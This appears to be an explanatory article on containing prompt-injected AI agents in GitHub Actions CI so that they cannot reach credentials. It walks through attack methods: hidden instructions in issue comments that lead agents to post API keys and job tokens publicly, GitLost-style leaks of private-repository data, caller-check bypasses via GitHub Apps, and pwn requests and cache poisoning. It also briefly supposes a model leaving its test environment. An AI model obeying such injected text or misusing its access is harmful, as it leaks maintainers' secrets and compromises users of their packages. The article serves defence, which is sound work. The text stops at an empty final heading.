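# Containing untrusted code and protecting credentials in CI runners and coding agents

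## What a hidden instruction can reach

Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests software each time someone changes it. Many projects run CI on GitHub, a code-hosting platform, and a growing number also run AI agents there to sort bug reports and review proposed changes. These agents read text that anyone with an account can write, and they run on machines that may hold the project's credentials. Someone whose bug report gets an agent to run a command may therefore reach those credentials without breaking into any account.

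A project keeps its code in a repository, a folder of source and configuration files and their history. People report faults by opening an issue, a post with a title and a body, and propose code changes by opening a pull request, which the maintainers accept or decline. Outsiders usually work in a fork, a copy of the repository that they control, and a pull request from a fork is called a fork pull request. Opening an issue or a pull request is an event that can start a workflow. A workflow is defined by a file in the repository that sets which events start a run, what steps the run takes and what permissions it has. GitHub divides a workflow into jobs and each job into steps, which are either shell scripts or ready-made components called actions. Each job runs on a CI runner, the machine that builds, tests or reviews the code. GitHub supplies a fresh virtual machine for each run, but owners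 can connect their own machines instead.

The runner often needs credentials, for instance to upload a finished package. A maintainer stores such a credential on GitHub as a repository secret, and according to GitHub's *Secrets*, a run can read it only if the workflow file explicitly includes it. GitHub blanks out secrets that a run prints to its log but does not guarantee this, because a program can transform a value before printing it. GitHub also automatically creates a job token, GITHUB_TOKEN, at the start of every job, which lets the job act on the repository. The token works only for that repository and expires when the job ends, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners.

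A coding agent is a language model plus a harness, the program that loads the model's context and offers it tools. The model produces only text, which the harness turns into shell commands, file reads and network requests. Where no person checks each step, the harness becomes the security boundary, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). The article covers the work of Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security who attacked three vendors' agents in the vendors' own repositories. Meged called the hidden text "just the delivery mechanism" and located the faults in how the harness decided what to trust.

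### From an issue to a command

Suppose a maintainer wants an agent to label new issues. When a stranger opens an issue, the workflow starts on a runner, and the harness assembles a prompt from the maintainer's instructions and the issue's title and body. The model receives the prompt as one sequence of tokens. If the body contains a line that reads like a further instruction, the model may respond with a command, which the harness executes on the runner with whatever credentials the workflow has placed there. The command runs with the owner's rights even though the stranger has none in the repository. A maintainer who looks at the issue may notice nothing, because the instruction can be inside an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display but the model still receives.

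In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also results from mixing trusted and untrusted content.

Script injection, an older weakness in workflows, is easy to confuse with hidden instructions because both can begin with a hostile issue. GitHub's *Script injections* explains it with a workflow that checks the title of a pull request. GitHub pastes the title into the script before the shell starts. If the title has a quotation mark in the right place, it closes the string early, and the shell runs the rest as a command. The attack depends on punctuation, so it fails if the workflow passes the title in an environment variable, which the shell treats as data.

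Attackers use this in practice. On September 1, 2026, somebody posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories. Most went up within 43 minutes, and each contained a shell command inside an HTML comment. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) relays these findings by the security firm Radware from a report in The Register. The commands could run only where a workflow pasted the text directly into shell code, and Radware found evidence of that in two cases.

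Prompt injection does not require an attacker to break out of a quoted string. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes script injection, which requires syntactic control over an interpreter, from prompt injection, which requires only semantic influence over an agent. Passing the text through an environment variable therefore does not help, because the model still reads it. The paper also describes two routes for an attack: the attacker's text can steer the agent's use of its own tools, or it can influence an answer that a later script acts on. Taking away the agent's tools closes only the first route. The paper's example of both comes from the repository of OpenAI's Codex, where a workflow gave the model an issue and a second job passed the model's answer to a shell script that applied labels.

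### The trifecta and PromptPwnd

In a June 2025 post, Willison argued that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He called this combination the lethal trifecta, which has become the usual name for the danger. One of his examples was a GitHub tool server, a program that lets a model operate GitHub. It had all three, because it could read private repositories, read public issues and create pull requests that anyone could see. He also observed that vendors had fixed almost all the reported attacks promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left, which did not make the model any less likely to follow hidden instructions.

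In December 2025 the security firm Aikido showed the same combination in CI. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes workflows that put the text of issues, pull requests or commits into a prompt and gave the agent powerful credentials and tools. One example was Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, a coding agent, where a workflow used the agent to sort issues. The run held a model API key, a Google Cloud access token and a job token that could write to issues and pull requests. The agent's tools only let it print text and view, comment on or edit issues. Daelman submitted a bug report containing a passage disguised as extra project instructions, and the agent wrote the model key and the job token into the body of the issue. He used a private copy of the repository and test credentials, so no real keys were exposed. Google fixed the workflow within four days.

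The secrets leaked through the issue page, which the agent needed to write to for its work, so the attack required no connection to an attacker's server. The workflow passed the issue's title and body in environment variables, which is the correct defence against script injection but did not prevent this leak.

Aikido, which sells a scanner for this fault, counted at least five Fortune 500 companies with the pattern. In a broader and more independent study, Wang and colleagues analysed 13,392 workflows that use AI-assisted actions and confirmed 496 exploitable vulnerabilities, about one for every 27 workflows. These can be exploited by an attacker who can open issues and pull requests or post comments but cannot touch workflow files or secrets. The risk depends heavily on who can start the agent. Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions run by default only for people with write access to the repository,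 and Daelman warned against the settings that open them to everybody. Most other products have no such restriction. Of the 1,033 actions that Wang and colleagues examined, 21 explicitly controlled who could call them, although nearly three in ten of the 1,033 did not use a language model.

Similar attacks still worked after the first round of fixes. In April 2026, Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reported that Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University had extracted model keys or access tokens from agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub, again through GitHub comments and commits.

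### Preventing and containing

A defender can try to prevent the model from following the hidden instruction by using training, warnings in the prompt and filters. A defender can also accept that the model will sometimes follow it, and contain the consequences with controls on everything around the model.

Prevention has improved a good deal. In August 2026 Anthropic published an evaluation in which an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios against three Claude models, and none succeeded. The models ran in Claude Code's auto mode, where an automated check replaces most requests for the user's approval. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, wanted more independent confirmation and described an attack that he could not see any such mode stopping. In that attack, one malicious package contains instructions for the agent to fetch some files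 before running the tests, and a second malicious package fetches them. Two months after the evaluation was published, the firm Forever Security got Codex to follow a planted file in more than 90% of attempts and Claude to follow a different one in about half, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026).

These results are compatible. Trajectory Labs ran a fixed set of 72 scenarios, whereas Forever's researchers found Claude much harder to fool than Codex and developed a very different attack for it. A real attacker can also change approach, so a perfect score on those 72 scenarios is weak evidence about a new one. As Willison complained earlier, a filter that catches 95% of attacks fails by the standards of web security, because an adversary keeps trying until one gets through.

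Containment starts from the opposite assumption, that an agent will misbehave. In *Under the hood*, a March 2026 account of GitHub's product for running agents in workflows, the company's engineers assume that an agent will try to read and write what it should not and will abuse legitimate channels. By default, everything in a GitHub action runs in a single trust domain, so any process on the runner can see the tokens in environment variables and configuration files. The engineers therefore aimed for an agent with no access to secrets. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which Willison covered in June 2026, is a purer example of containment. It restricts outbound requests, but OpenAI says that injected text can still reach the model and distort its answer.

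A model that refuses hidden instructions more often still helps, because fewer attacks reach the other defences. But its refusal rate measures only past attempts, whereas a maintainer can check whether a run holds a publishing token by reading the workflow file.

### The containment argument

The case for relying on infrastructure has three premises.

1. To steal a secret through an agent, an attacker needs four conditions to hold together. The workflow gives the secret to the run. The steered process can read it. The secret can leave for a place where the attacker can see it. It is still useful when the attacker tries it.
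2. All four depend on the workflow file, the operating system, the network and the issuer of the credential, and none depends on the model's judgement.
3. For each secret, the maintainers or the platform can make at least one condition false while the agent still does its job.

It follows that theft need not depend on the model's refusal.

The conditions refine Willison's trifecta. They leave out exposure to untrusted content, because a review agent on a public project must read outside contributions to do its job. They split access to private data into two conditions, because a secret can be on the runner but out of the agent's reach. They also add usefulness, which matters more for credentials than for other private data, such as a customer list, because a stolen token can expire.

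The first premise is close to a definition, and the second is sound if "can read" is taken literally, to include secrets the designers meant to hide from the agent. In Guan's attack on GitHub's Copilot agent, GitHub had filtered sensitive variables out of the agent's shell, but the parent process kept them and the agent could read them there.

The argument depends most on the third premise, an empirical claim that could fail for some secrets and hold for others. The model key is hard to isolate because something has to present it every time the agent calls the model. The exit is hard to close because a review agent's job is to post text in public. Meged told Help Net Security that he was still recovering secrets after several rounds of fixes by Anthropic, by then with no outbound connection to an attacker. Secrets also vary in how useful they are to an attacker, since a token that lasts an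 hour can still be used by someone who acts within that hour.

The main objection is that the argument is right but incomplete, because an agent can misuse a credential without stealing it. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* showed that a crafted public issue could make an agent in GitHub's workflow product disclose data from the same organisation's private repositories. The attacker needed no credential, because the agent used its own organisation-wide read access and posted the data as public comments. Cross's *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed an attack of this kind outside the laboratory. GitHub's engineers concede the general point, so they also hold back and check whatever an agent tries to write.

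### An example repository

Suppose a small public code library has a review agent that comments on every pull request, including those from forks. The maintainers keep all their automation in one workflow, which also deploys the project's website and publishes releases. We assume the worst case, in which a run started by a stranger receives all four of the workflow's credentials.

| Credential | Purpose | Works until | Necessary for a review? |
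|---|---|---|---|
| Job token | Reading the code, posting comments | The job ends, six hours at most | Yes |
| Model API key | Calling the language model | Someone revokes it | Yes |
| Cloud deployment role, which the run takes on with a stored key | Updating the website | Someone revokes the key | No |
| Package publishing token | Releasing new versions | Someone revokes it | No |

An attacker would most want the publishing token, because a malicious release can affect everyone who installs it, not just the project. In the Clinejection attack on the coding agent Cline, summarised by Wang and colleagues, a prompt injection in an issue, chained with tampering in a build cache, compromised the release workflow and led to the unauthorised publication of a package.

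The cloud role comes second because an attacker who steals it briefly can use it to gain lasting access. This happened in a November 2026 campaign, although that campaign began with stolen GitHub accounts and involved no prompt injection. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026), the malware ran in more than 1,800 repositories and sent their workflow secrets and cloud credentials to the attacker. The attacker used them to create long-lived keys on Amazon's cloud, to rewrite a role's trust policy so that it accepted any Amazon account, and to add sign-in credentials on Microsoft's cloud that kept working after the victims replaced every token.

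The same malware collected keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI services. In the example library, a thief with the model key could run models at the maintainers' expense until someone noticed the bill. The job token is the least useful to a thief because it works on only one repository and expires within hours. If it has write permission, the thief can still use it to alter code in that time. But GitHub does not start another workflow when a change is pushed with a job token, so the thief cannot trigger the release steps just by pushing a bad version. Two kinds of event that start workflows on request are exempt from this rule.

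Reviewing a pull request does not require the publishing token or the cloud role. The agent can reach them only because the maintainers put reviewing and releasing in the same workflow.

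## Which runs are given secrets

In the example library, a stranger's pull request starts a run that holds a publishing token. The run gets the token only if the maintainers include it in the workflow and the event that starts the run has access to repository secrets. GitHub offers two main events for pull requests, pull_request and pull_request_target. For a pull request from a fork, only pull_request_target gives the run secrets.

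### Two events for the same pull request

GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the events differ first in whose workflow file runs. Under pull_request, GitHub takes the file from the merge commit, a trial combination of the proposed change and the existing code. If the pull request comes from a fork, an outsider controls that commit and can add any steps to the workflow. GitHub therefore treats the run as untrusted. It makes the job token read-only, withholds other secrets and may require a maintainer to approve the run.

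Under pull_request_target, GitHub takes the workflow file from the repository's default branch, which outsiders cannot change. The actions/checkout action, which workflows usually use to download code, also fetches the default branch unless the workflow specifies something else. Because only the maintainers' code runs by default, GitHub provides the secrets and a job token with write access. Maintainers use the event to label outside contributions or post the results of checks on them. It is a privileged trigger, an event that an outsider can cause but that starts a run with the repository's secrets and permissions.

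| What a fork pull request gets | pull_request | pull_request_target |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file | From the merge commit, which the outsider controls | From the default branch |
| Code fetched by default | The merge commit | The default branch |
| Job token | Read-only | Can write, unless the workflow restricts it |
| Repository secrets | None | Any that the workflow includes |
| Build cache | Saves entries only for its own pull request | Reads the default branch's entries but cannot save new ones |

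The build cache keeps downloaded packages and other files so that later runs do not have to fetch them again. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* warns that a release workflow may restore a file that an attacker planted in the cache and execute it with the release credentials. The Clinejection attack included this step. GitHub now gives pull_request_target runs read-only access to the default branch's cache unless the workflow declares a cache mode that allows writing.

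Secrets are safe from the fork's code under pull_request_target only if the run never executes that code. Maintainers often break this rule because they want to test an outside contribution with a secret, such as the password to a private package registry. They point actions/checkout at the latest commit in the fork and then run the tests. The checkout executes nothing, but the test command runs files that the outsider wrote, and these can read the repository's credentials. A malicious build script, dependency or configuration file works equally well. This attack is called a "pwn request", and GitHub names it as the root cause of several supply-chain compromises. The same mistake is possible under any event that carries secrets, such as issue_comment, which a new comment triggers, or workflow_run, which starts one workflow after another.

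Suppose the example library's maintainers choose `pull_request`. On a pull request from a fork, the agent receives no model key, so it cannot call the model, and its read-only job token could not post a review anyway. The maintainers want reviews of outside contributions, so they switch to `pull_request_target`. The run now receives all four credentials, because a single workflow includes them all. If that workflow also runs the fork's tests, an attacker can modify a test to read the publishing token directly, without prompt injection.

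The maintainers can fix most of this by splitting the workflow into three:

- A review workflow runs on pull_request_target. It includes the model key and no other stored secret, and it limits the job token to reading code and commenting on pull requests.
- A test workflow runs the fork's code on pull_request, without secrets.
- A release workflow includes the publishing token and the cloud role, and it starts only when a maintainer pushes a release.

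Runs that a stranger can start no longer receive the publishing token or the cloud role, and the reviews are as good as before. This change required some reorganisation, but it meets the first condition of the containment argument for these two credentials.

The split depends on maintainers writing every workflow file correctly, because any workflow can include any repository secret. GitHub (2026) acknowledged in a March roadmap that secrets scoped to a whole repository or organisation are difficult to use safely. Maintainers can also attach a secret to an environment, a named deployment target with rules about which branches may use it. These rules used to check the branch a pull request came from, whose name an outsider can choose. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) ended this, and for pull_request_target the rules now check the default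 branch. An environment open only to the default branch therefore accepts pull_request_target runs, so the branch rule alone does not keep a production secret out of a badly written review workflow.

### GitHub's changes in 2026

On June 18, 2026, GitHub released version 7 of actions/checkout, which stops with an error if a pull_request_target run tries to fetch a fork's pull request code (GitHub, 2026). The check compares the requested repository, reference and commit with those of the fork pull request. It also covers workflow_run when a pull request started the earlier workflow.

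GitHub planned to add the check to older supported versions on July 16 but postponed the change the day before. By July 30, the check had reached workflows that follow a major version such as v4, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026). Version 1 does not get it, and projects that pin the action to an exact commit or minor release have to upgrade manually. Many projects pin actions this way to defend against tampering, so some of the more careful ones will get the check late.

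A maintainer can turn the check off with an input called allow-unsafe-pr-checkout. GitHub kept this option for jobs that need both the fork's code and a secret, such as coverage reports that depend on a private registry, and chose the name so that reviewers would notice it. The check does not cover a script that downloads the fork's code with git, a workflow started by issue_comment, or code from an unrelated third repository. The security firm Socket (2026) noted that the danger had been public for years, and The Hacker News (2026) quoted Socket as calling the change "a guardrail, not a complete solution".

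Also on June 18, GitHub (2026) released a preview of workflow execution protections, which became generally available by late September. Administrators can write rules about which events may start workflows and which people or apps may do so, and GitHub applies them before a run begins. Previously, the workflow file in the triggering commit set the conditions for the run, so an attacker who could edit the file could change them. The new rules are stored outside the file and can cover a whole organisation, so one carelessly written workflow no longer determines by itself which runs are allowed. Administrators can first use evaluate mode, which records what a rule would block without blocking it.

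GitHub built a default policy on this system. It blocks pull_request_target in every public repository without its own event policy, but not in private or internal repositories. On November 23, 2026, the policy was still in evaluate mode, so the affected workflows continued to run. GitHub has scheduled enforcement to begin on December 2, 2026. Maintainers who need the event must write a policy that explicitly allows it.

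If the example library has no policy of its own, its review agent will stop running when enforcement begins. The maintainers will then probably allow the event, because they cannot review fork pull requests automatically without it. The default policy should therefore remove many forgotten and unnecessary uses of pull_request_target, but it will do little for projects that depend on an agent. The policy does not cover agents that sort issues, because a different event starts them.

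### Agents that only read the text

Blocking the checkout does not protect an agent that only reads a pull request. The event includes the title and description, and the agent can fetch the changed lines through GitHub's API, so the fork's files never need to be on the runner's disk. GitHub advises maintainers to inspect fork code only as data and never to execute it. Unlike a conventional program that counts lines or checks formatting, a language model cannot reliably follow this advice, because it may treat a sentence in the description as an instruction.

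Wang and colleagues call this weakness Agentic Workflow Injection. It has two routes, which they call Prompt-to-Agent (through the agent's own tools) and Prompt-to-Script (through a later script that acts on the model's answer). In the Codex workflow with both routes, the maintainers had opened the agent to all users.

The researchers looked for these routes with taint analysis, which marks data an attacker can control and follows it through a program. Their tool, TaintAWI, works in four steps.

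1. It marks the sources, the values that an outsider can write, such as issue bodies, pull request titles, comments, branch names and commit messages.
2. It builds a graph of the workflow, in which a connection from one value to another means that data may flow between them. This includes data that passes from one job to another. Every value that a marked value can reach becomes marked as well.
3. It looks for sinks, the places where marked data could do harm. For Prompt-to-Agent, a sink is the prompt of an action whose model has tools. For Prompt-to-Script, it is a later operation that uses the model's answer to change something, such as a command that edits an issue or pushes code.
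4. It discards any route that a guard closes to outsiders, such as a list of permitted users or a condition that only maintainers can meet.

The model is the difficult part to analyze because ordinary taint analysis follows copies of data, and a model can act on a stranger's instruction without repeating any of it. The researchers therefore err on the side of caution and assume that marked input affects all of the output. If any marked value *u* belongs to Prompt(*A*), the prompt inputs of an action *A*, the tool marks every value in Output(*A*), whatever the model wrote. The researchers also do not count a warning in the prompt as a guard, because a line telling the model to ignore injected instructions is part of the same text that the attacker is trying to influence.

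TaintAWI reported 519 vulnerabilities, of which the researchers confirmed 496, a precision of 95.6%. Of the confirmed cases, 343 were previously unknown. The researchers prioritized 187 of these when notifying maintainers. They received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases when the paper appeared.

High precision means few false alarms, but it does not measure how many vulnerabilities the tool missed. Not all 496 workflows would leak a secret, because the study counts an attack as successful if an outsider can steer the agent or a later script, which in some workflows might only produce a wrong label. The researchers found the workflows by searching for references to known actions, so the sample can miss projects that run an agent directly from a script. The study supports the claim that strangers can influence privileged agents in hundreds of projects, but it does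 not establish how many of those projects could lose a credential.

Its figure for access control, 21 of 1,033 actions, also needs care because only 160 of the actions give a model tools, while another 572 mainly return text. The researchers classified the actions with a language model and checked a random sample of 100 by hand, and 95.9% of the fields matched. Counting by use is more reassuring. Anthropic's claude-code-action and OpenAI's codex-action both have caller controls, and they appear in 5,212 and 492 of the 13,392 workflows, respectively. The other eight of the ten most widely used actions, including Google's action for Gemini CLI, have none, so maintainers who use them have to write the restriction into the workflow themselves.

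### Who is allowed to start the agent

Restricting who can start the agent is another way to remove the first condition, because strangers then cannot direct it to the secrets in its run. By default, claude-code-action accepts only people with write access to the repository. RyotaK, who works for the security company GMO Flatt Security, described how he got past this check in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026). He reported the fault to Anthropic in January 2026.

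The check looked up the permissions of the account that caused the event, but it accepted every GitHub App without doing so. A GitHub App is an identity that a developer registers so that a program can act on GitHub. Anyone can register one, and an app can open an issue in any public repository, even where nobody has installed it. Anthropic's code treated any app that could act on the repository as if an administrator had installed it. An attacker could therefore register an app, install it on their own repository and use it to open an issue in the target. When someone mentions Claude in a comment, the action runs in "tag mode", which also checked that the caller was human. Agent mode, in which the workflow supplies the prompt, had no such check.

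The attacker could gain more than the secrets listed in the workflow file. The run had permission to request a signed statement of its identity from GitHub. OIDC federation uses such statements to give runs temporary credentials, so that they don't have to store permanent ones. The action exchanged the statement at Anthropic's server for a token that could write to code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. RyotaK showed that an injected agent could reveal the credentials for requesting the statement in the text of an issue, and that an attacker could then repeat the exchange. The permission needs the same attention as a stored key, because a maintainer who checks the workflow file for secrets would see only the permission and not the token.

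Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that use it. Anthropic fixed the bypass within four days by adding the human check to agent mode.

RyotaK then reported a weakness that attackers could exploit without the bypass. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let any user start the agent and gave it a job token that could edit issues. The documentation called letting any user start the agent a significant risk but accepted it for jobs with very limited permissions. RyotaK objected that even such a run has access to the model key. The workflow also published a summary of the agent's work on a public page, where a prompt-injected agent could write the job token.

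With that token, an attacker could edit an issue that a trusted user had just opened, before a second workflow read it. The second workflow checked the trusted user who had opened the issue, but then gave the model the attacker's text. Anthropic turned the public summary off by default and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the triggering event. In February 2026, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration in the repository of Cline, the coding agent in the Clinejection case.

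A later fault also involved the distinction between the user who triggers a run and the text the run reads. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* examined a newer version of the action, which used the time of a maintainer's authorisation to decide which content to accept. The action could instead take the time from an event caused by a user with fewer rights, so text written after the maintainer's authorisation could reach a run with write access.

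Caller checks are still worth having because they stop strangers from starting the agent at will. They also protect the project's budget, since OWASP warns that attackers can run up a bill by repeatedly triggering a paid model. RyotaK, who has reported around 50 ways past Claude Code's permission system, advises against opening the action to users without write access, even when the run has few permissions. But a caller check cannot establish who wrote the text the model reads. If a maintainer asks the agent to review a fork pull request, the caller is trusted, but the model is still reading a stranger's work.

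### What human approval can stop

GitHub can also make a run wait until a person approves it. Its approval policy for fork pull requests applies to pull_request and related events, where the run receives no secrets, and GitHub says the policy is meant to prevent abuse of computing time. On July 28, 2026, GitHub (2026) added a hold aimed at credential theft. If GitHub identifies a run in a public repository as potentially malicious, the run does not start until a collaborator with write access approves it. GitHub applies the hold automatically, and most runs continue without delay. TechRepublic notes that GitHub has not disclosed what signals it uses or how often it expects to hold a harmless run.

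The GhostAction campaign is a rough test of the hold. Attackers use stolen developer credentials to plant workflows that send a repository's secrets to their server. They do not need prompt injection, because the credentials already let them change workflow files. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, discovered the campaign in September 2025 through a workflow that a compromised account had added to the FastUUID project and named as a security check. That wave came before the hold and compromised 817 repositories and 3,325 secrets.

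The attackers returned in August and September 2026. ENTER.CO's *Hackers robaron accesos de GitHub y apuntaron a claves de OpenAI*, which relays GitGuardian's findings, reports that GitHub's approval controls stopped most of the malicious workflows, although the attackers still stole 26 secrets from 13 repositories. By October 5, owners had cleaned up 124 of the 772 affected repositories. The two waves reached a similar number of repositories, but the confirmed loss fell from thousands of secrets to a few dozen at most. This is good evidence that holding runs for approval helps, though the attackers' methods and choice of victims may also have changed.

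The next wave was much larger and was not blocked at first. On October 8 and 9 the attackers reached repositories belonging to about 3,000 users and organisations and tried to take 3,174 secrets. GitGuardian stresses that nobody knows how many they obtained. Socket confirmed that the malicious workflow had run in affected repositories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (2026). GitHub began to block it on October 9, and GitGuardian says that further waves on October 10 and 12 extracted nothing. Some delay is to be expected when a control has to recognise an attack before it can stop it.

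The hold was more consistent against Gheist, a separate campaign that the security company Wiz had tracked since September 15. Attackers used stolen tokens to plant workflows that print secrets into a log. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* reports that every public Gheist run Wiz examined stayed on hold. The hold does not cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run themselves, so the workflows completed there. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports that the exposed secrets include credentials attached to environments, often those for production systems.

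A review agent could wait for approval on every fork pull request, so that strangers couldn't reach its model key before then. But this would remove most of the automation. The maintainers of the example library want the agent to look at contributions before they do, and under this rule one of them has to read each contribution first. They would also have to read the raw text, because instructions can be hidden in HTML comments, which the normal page doesn't show. A busy maintainer may approve runs just to clear the queue, which TechRepublic warns against. The approval is also only meaningful if the agent reads the same version of the text that the maintainer saw.

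Approval protects least against someone who controls a maintainer's account, because that person can give the approval. GitHub now requires a signed-in web session to release a held run. Under the older procedure for fork runs, a suitable access token could approve a run through the API, according to Wombatech's *Upcoming breaking changes and releases for GitHub Actions* (2025), a copy of GitHub's announcement. A thief with only a token can therefore no longer release a held run, but one who controls the maintainer's browser session still can.

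Such an attacker can also bypass the example library's division into separate workflows. By default, anyone with write access can trigger workflows, so the attacker can use a stolen account to add a workflow file that uses the publishing token and start it with a push, without involving an agent. Attackers used stolen accounts this way in November's campaign, which Help Net Security covered. Execution protections can reduce the risk by letting most contributors write code without being able to start workflows. The maintainer who publishes releases must still be able to start them, so an attacker who steals that person's account can still get the token.

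## Isolated and disposable runners

After the maintainers split their workflow, the example library's review agent has a model key and a limited job token, but not the publishing token or the cloud role. A hidden instruction may still get the agent to run a command. Isolation limits what that command can reach while it runs. Disposability means the machine is destroyed after the job, which limits what the command can leave behind. A runner can have either property without the other.

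### Four grades of isolation

A process is isolated from a resource, such as a file, another process or an internal server, if it can read or change that resource only through a mechanism it does not control. Calling a runner "isolated" means little without naming the resource, because a program that cannot reach the host's disk may still have a publishing token in its own memory.

The four common grades of isolation differ in which software enforces the boundary, and so in what an attacker already running code inside must defeat to escape.

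| Grade | What enforces the limit | What an attacker inside must still defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel, which applies a set of rules to one program and its children | The rules, if they leave a gap, or the kernel |
| Container | The host's kernel, which gives the container its own view of files, processes and network | The shared kernel, or a setting that connects the container to the host |
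| MicroVM | A hypervisor with very few virtual devices, under a separate kernel | The hypervisor or one of those few devices |
| Full virtual machine | A hypervisor with a full set of virtual devices, under a separate kernel | The hypervisor or one of its many devices |

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs use it to open files, start other programs and send network traffic. In a process sandbox, the kernel blocks any request that the rules do not allow. Agents on developers' own machines often run in this kind of sandbox. In a container, the program has its own file system, but the host's kernel still handles every request, so one kernel fault can expose the host and all its other containers. Misconfiguration is often easier to exploit than a kernel fault. For example, a process that can control Docker, the program that starts containers, can usually use it to start a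 new container with the host's whole disk attached.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that divides the physical hardware among virtual machines and emulates devices such as disks and network cards. Those emulated devices are complicated and have had exploitable bugs. A microVM leaves most of them out, so it starts faster and gives an attacker fewer devices to attack.

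GitHub's product for running agents in workflows combines these grades by running the agent in a container inside the runner, which is a virtual machine. The firewall and the gateway to the agent's tools run in separate trusted containers, and only trusted components handle the credentials. GitHub expects these limits to hold even if an attacker can execute any code inside the agent's container. They would also apply to a model that tried to leave a test environment on its own initiative.

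None of the attacks on CI agents described so far involved breaking out of a virtual machine, because the secrets were already inside it.

### Steps in one job share a trust domain

GitHub runs all the steps of an ordinary job on one machine, where they share a working directory and normally a user account. An agent may be one of those steps, alongside others that download code, run tests or upload results. The steps form a single trust domain, meaning that nothing on the machine protects one from another. GitHub's engineers call this a feature for conventional automation because it makes steps fast and easy to combine. The lack of isolation becomes dangerous when one step is an agent that reads text written by strangers.

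Suppose the example library's maintainers add a step that uploads a report to a paid service after the agent finishes its review. Only the upload step receives the service's password. But an injected command could have replaced the upload program on disk or left a process running in the background. The password then goes to the attacker's program, although the agent never had it. Running the agent first therefore does not protect later steps, and running it last is also unsafe if an earlier step has written a credential to a configuration file.

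The maintainers can solve this by moving the upload to a separate job. On GitHub's hosted runners, every job gets its own virtual machine, so an attacker in the review job would have to break the hypervisor to reach the upload job directly. The upload job must still treat the report as untrusted data, because the agent may have written it under an attacker's influence.

Only a boundary inside the machine can keep the model key away from the agent. A separate job does not protect the key, because the agent's own job has to use it, and stronger isolation around the machine does not help, because the key and the agent are both inside it.

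### What destroying the machine achieves

An operator creates an ephemeral runner for a single job and then destroys it. This protects other jobs' secrets in two ways. A program that an attacker installs cannot persist on the machine until a later job runs with better credentials, and an attacker cannot search the disk for files that an earlier job left behind.

Destroying the runner after a job does not protect secrets that the job can read, because an attacker can steal them with one web request or one public comment and does not need the machine afterwards. In the PromptPwnd test, the agent wrote the model key and the job token into an issue, which would have stayed on GitHub after the runner was gone. The job token would have expired soon after because GitHub limits its lifetime, whether or not GitHub destroyed the machine. The model key would have worked until someone revoked it.

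Disposable runners help protect secrets that the workflow gives to runs other than the attacked one, because they prevent the attacker from getting into those runs through a shared machine. For a secret that the workflow gives to the attacked run itself, they remove none of the four conditions in the containment argument.

### Hosted and self-hosted runners

Many organisations run GitHub Actions jobs on their own machines because they need special hardware, lower costs or access to internal systems. These self-hosted runners are persistent by default and run one job after another on the same disk.

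Reusing a machine between jobs can undo the separation of workflows. Under `pull_request`, GitHub withholds secrets from a fork's code, so the example library can safely run a stranger's tests on a GitHub-hosted machine. On a persistent machine, the same tests could install a program that waits for the release workflow and copies its publishing token. The attacker would then have got from an untrusted run to a trusted one, even though GitHub had applied its rules for each event correctly. GitHub therefore recommends self-hosted runners only for private repositories, where strangers cannot propose changes.

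Owners can register a self-hosted runner as ephemeral, so that GitHub gives it only one job. They still have to arrange for the machine to be wiped or destroyed. Even then, the job runs on the owner's infrastructure rather than GitHub's.

| | Hosted by GitHub | Self-hosted, persistent | Self-hosted, ephemeral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and programs from earlier jobs | Gone | May remain | Gone, if the owner destroys the machine |
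| The owner's internal network | Out of reach by default | Usually within reach | Usually within reach |
| A cloud role attached to the machine | None from the owner | Within reach, if the owner attached one | Within reach, if the owner attached one |
| A secret that leaves during the job | Lost | Lost | Lost |

A runner inside a company's network can often connect to databases, package registries and test servers that the internet cannot reach. Some of these systems may not require a password, because their owners assume that anyone on the network is an employee. An injected command on that runner has the same access.

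Cloud providers run a metadata service at a fixed address, where a virtual machine can look up information about itself. If the owner has attached a role to the machine, the service also returns temporary credentials for that role. Any process that can reach the address can normally request them, including a command triggered by a hidden instruction. Newer versions of the service require the caller to obtain a session token first. This stops some attacks in which an outsider tricks a web server into forwarding a request, but code running on the machine can obtain the token itself.

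The role is an example of ambient authority, power that a program has only because of where it runs. It weakens one advantage of containment, which is that a maintainer can read the workflow file to see what a run can reach. On a self-hosted runner, the file may list no secrets even though the machine can delete a production database. The owner can avoid this by giving machines that run agents either no role or one with very few rights, and by blocking the metadata address with a network rule.

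Hosted ephemeral runners are therefore the better choice for an agent that reads text from strangers, unless it needs something on the internal network. However, Cline was using them when it lost control of a publishing token.

### The Cline incident

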